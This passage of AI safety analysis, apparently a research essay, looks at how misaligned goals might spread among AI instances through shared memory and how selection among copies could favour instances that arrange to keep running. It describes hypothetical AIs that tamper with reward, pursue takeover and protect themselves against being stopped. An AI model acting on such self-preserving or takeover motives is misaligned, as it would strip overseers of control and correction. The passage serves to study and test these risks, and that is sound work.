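One instance of an AI might also pass a wider goal to others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes how an instance might come to pursue an ambitious goal by chance, because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, or because reward no longer made sense in its situation. It could then spread that goal through stored memory, shared documents or further training. The post cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X as an example of a trait spreading this way. That trait was a persona rather than a time horizon, but the mechanism could be similar.

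The goal needs to arise only once, which makes it hard to detect in advance. If one instance in 100,000 adopted it, a test of 10,000 instances would have about a 10% chance of including one that did, while a deployment of a million would contain about ten. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* makes the same general point, that testing may miss a goal that appears only rarely or only on inputs an AI meets in real use.

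An on-episode reward-seeker might have little reason to resist a wider goal. Suppose its notes gradually stop referring to "my score" and start referring to "our scores". It loses nothing by going along with the change as long as its reward today doesn't fall, and after a takeover its reward is at the maximum either way. If the wider goal took hold, instances that would each have stopped defending the signal at the end of a day would defend it for their successors, with no planned end.

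The discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* contains a serious objection to this argument. If training produced a short-sighted reward-seeker when it could have produced an AI with hidden long-term aims, this suggests that such aims don't come easily to models of that kind. Whatever made them rare in training would probably also make them rarer, and slower to spread, in use. This is a reason to lower the estimate, but it doesn't rule out the spread, because use involves far more instances and much longer stretches of work than testing does. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, and thinks this kind of spread is, "among implausible options", the most plausible way that an AI company could directly lose control of AIs it uses internally.

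The argument would gain support if instances that shared a memory over several weeks became more willing to give up reward for one another, and if wiping the memory reversed the effect. If the willingness did not grow, or appeared just as often in instances with no shared memory, then shared memory would probably not be what makes instances give up reward for one another.

Before a takeover, the training pressure against helping other instances could keep the horizon short, but that pressure disappears once the reward signal is stuck at its maximum. Common algorithms strengthen an action according to how far its return exceeds the expected return, and if every action gets the maximum, none exceeds it. Further training would then favour neither short nor long horizons, unless the AI or its developers kept some instances on rewards that had not been tampered with.

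### Selection among copies

Even if no instance changed its goals, the mix of instances could change. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets that motive selected. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run will work to stay in use, because that leads to more paperclips, while an AI that wants a high score today has no such reason to keep running tomorrow.

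Suppose a wireheaded AI has 1,000 copies, one of which cares about lasting and arranges to keep running. If 1% of the others stop each day and nothing replaces them, that copy will make up half of those left after about 690 days, or sooner if it also copies itself. The survivors would protect themselves indefinitely, but they would protect the reward signal only if they also wanted reward or needed it in order to keep running.

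Selection of this kind requires copies that differ and pass on their differences. If a scheduler starts every instance from the same weights with an empty memory, a copy that cares about surviving cannot pass on that concern. Selection may also act only over a short period, as it did among the learners that Krueger and his co-authors studied. A system that replaced its slowest copies each week could favour copies that planned for the week and did not care about the next year.

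Researchers could run a closed population of instances that can copy themselves and write notes for their copies, and measure how patient the instances were at the start and after many generations. If patience rose only when copies inherited notes or changed weights, selection or drift would be the likely cause. To separate the two, researchers could copy instances at random, regardless of how long each had kept itself running. Any remaining rise would have to come from drift.
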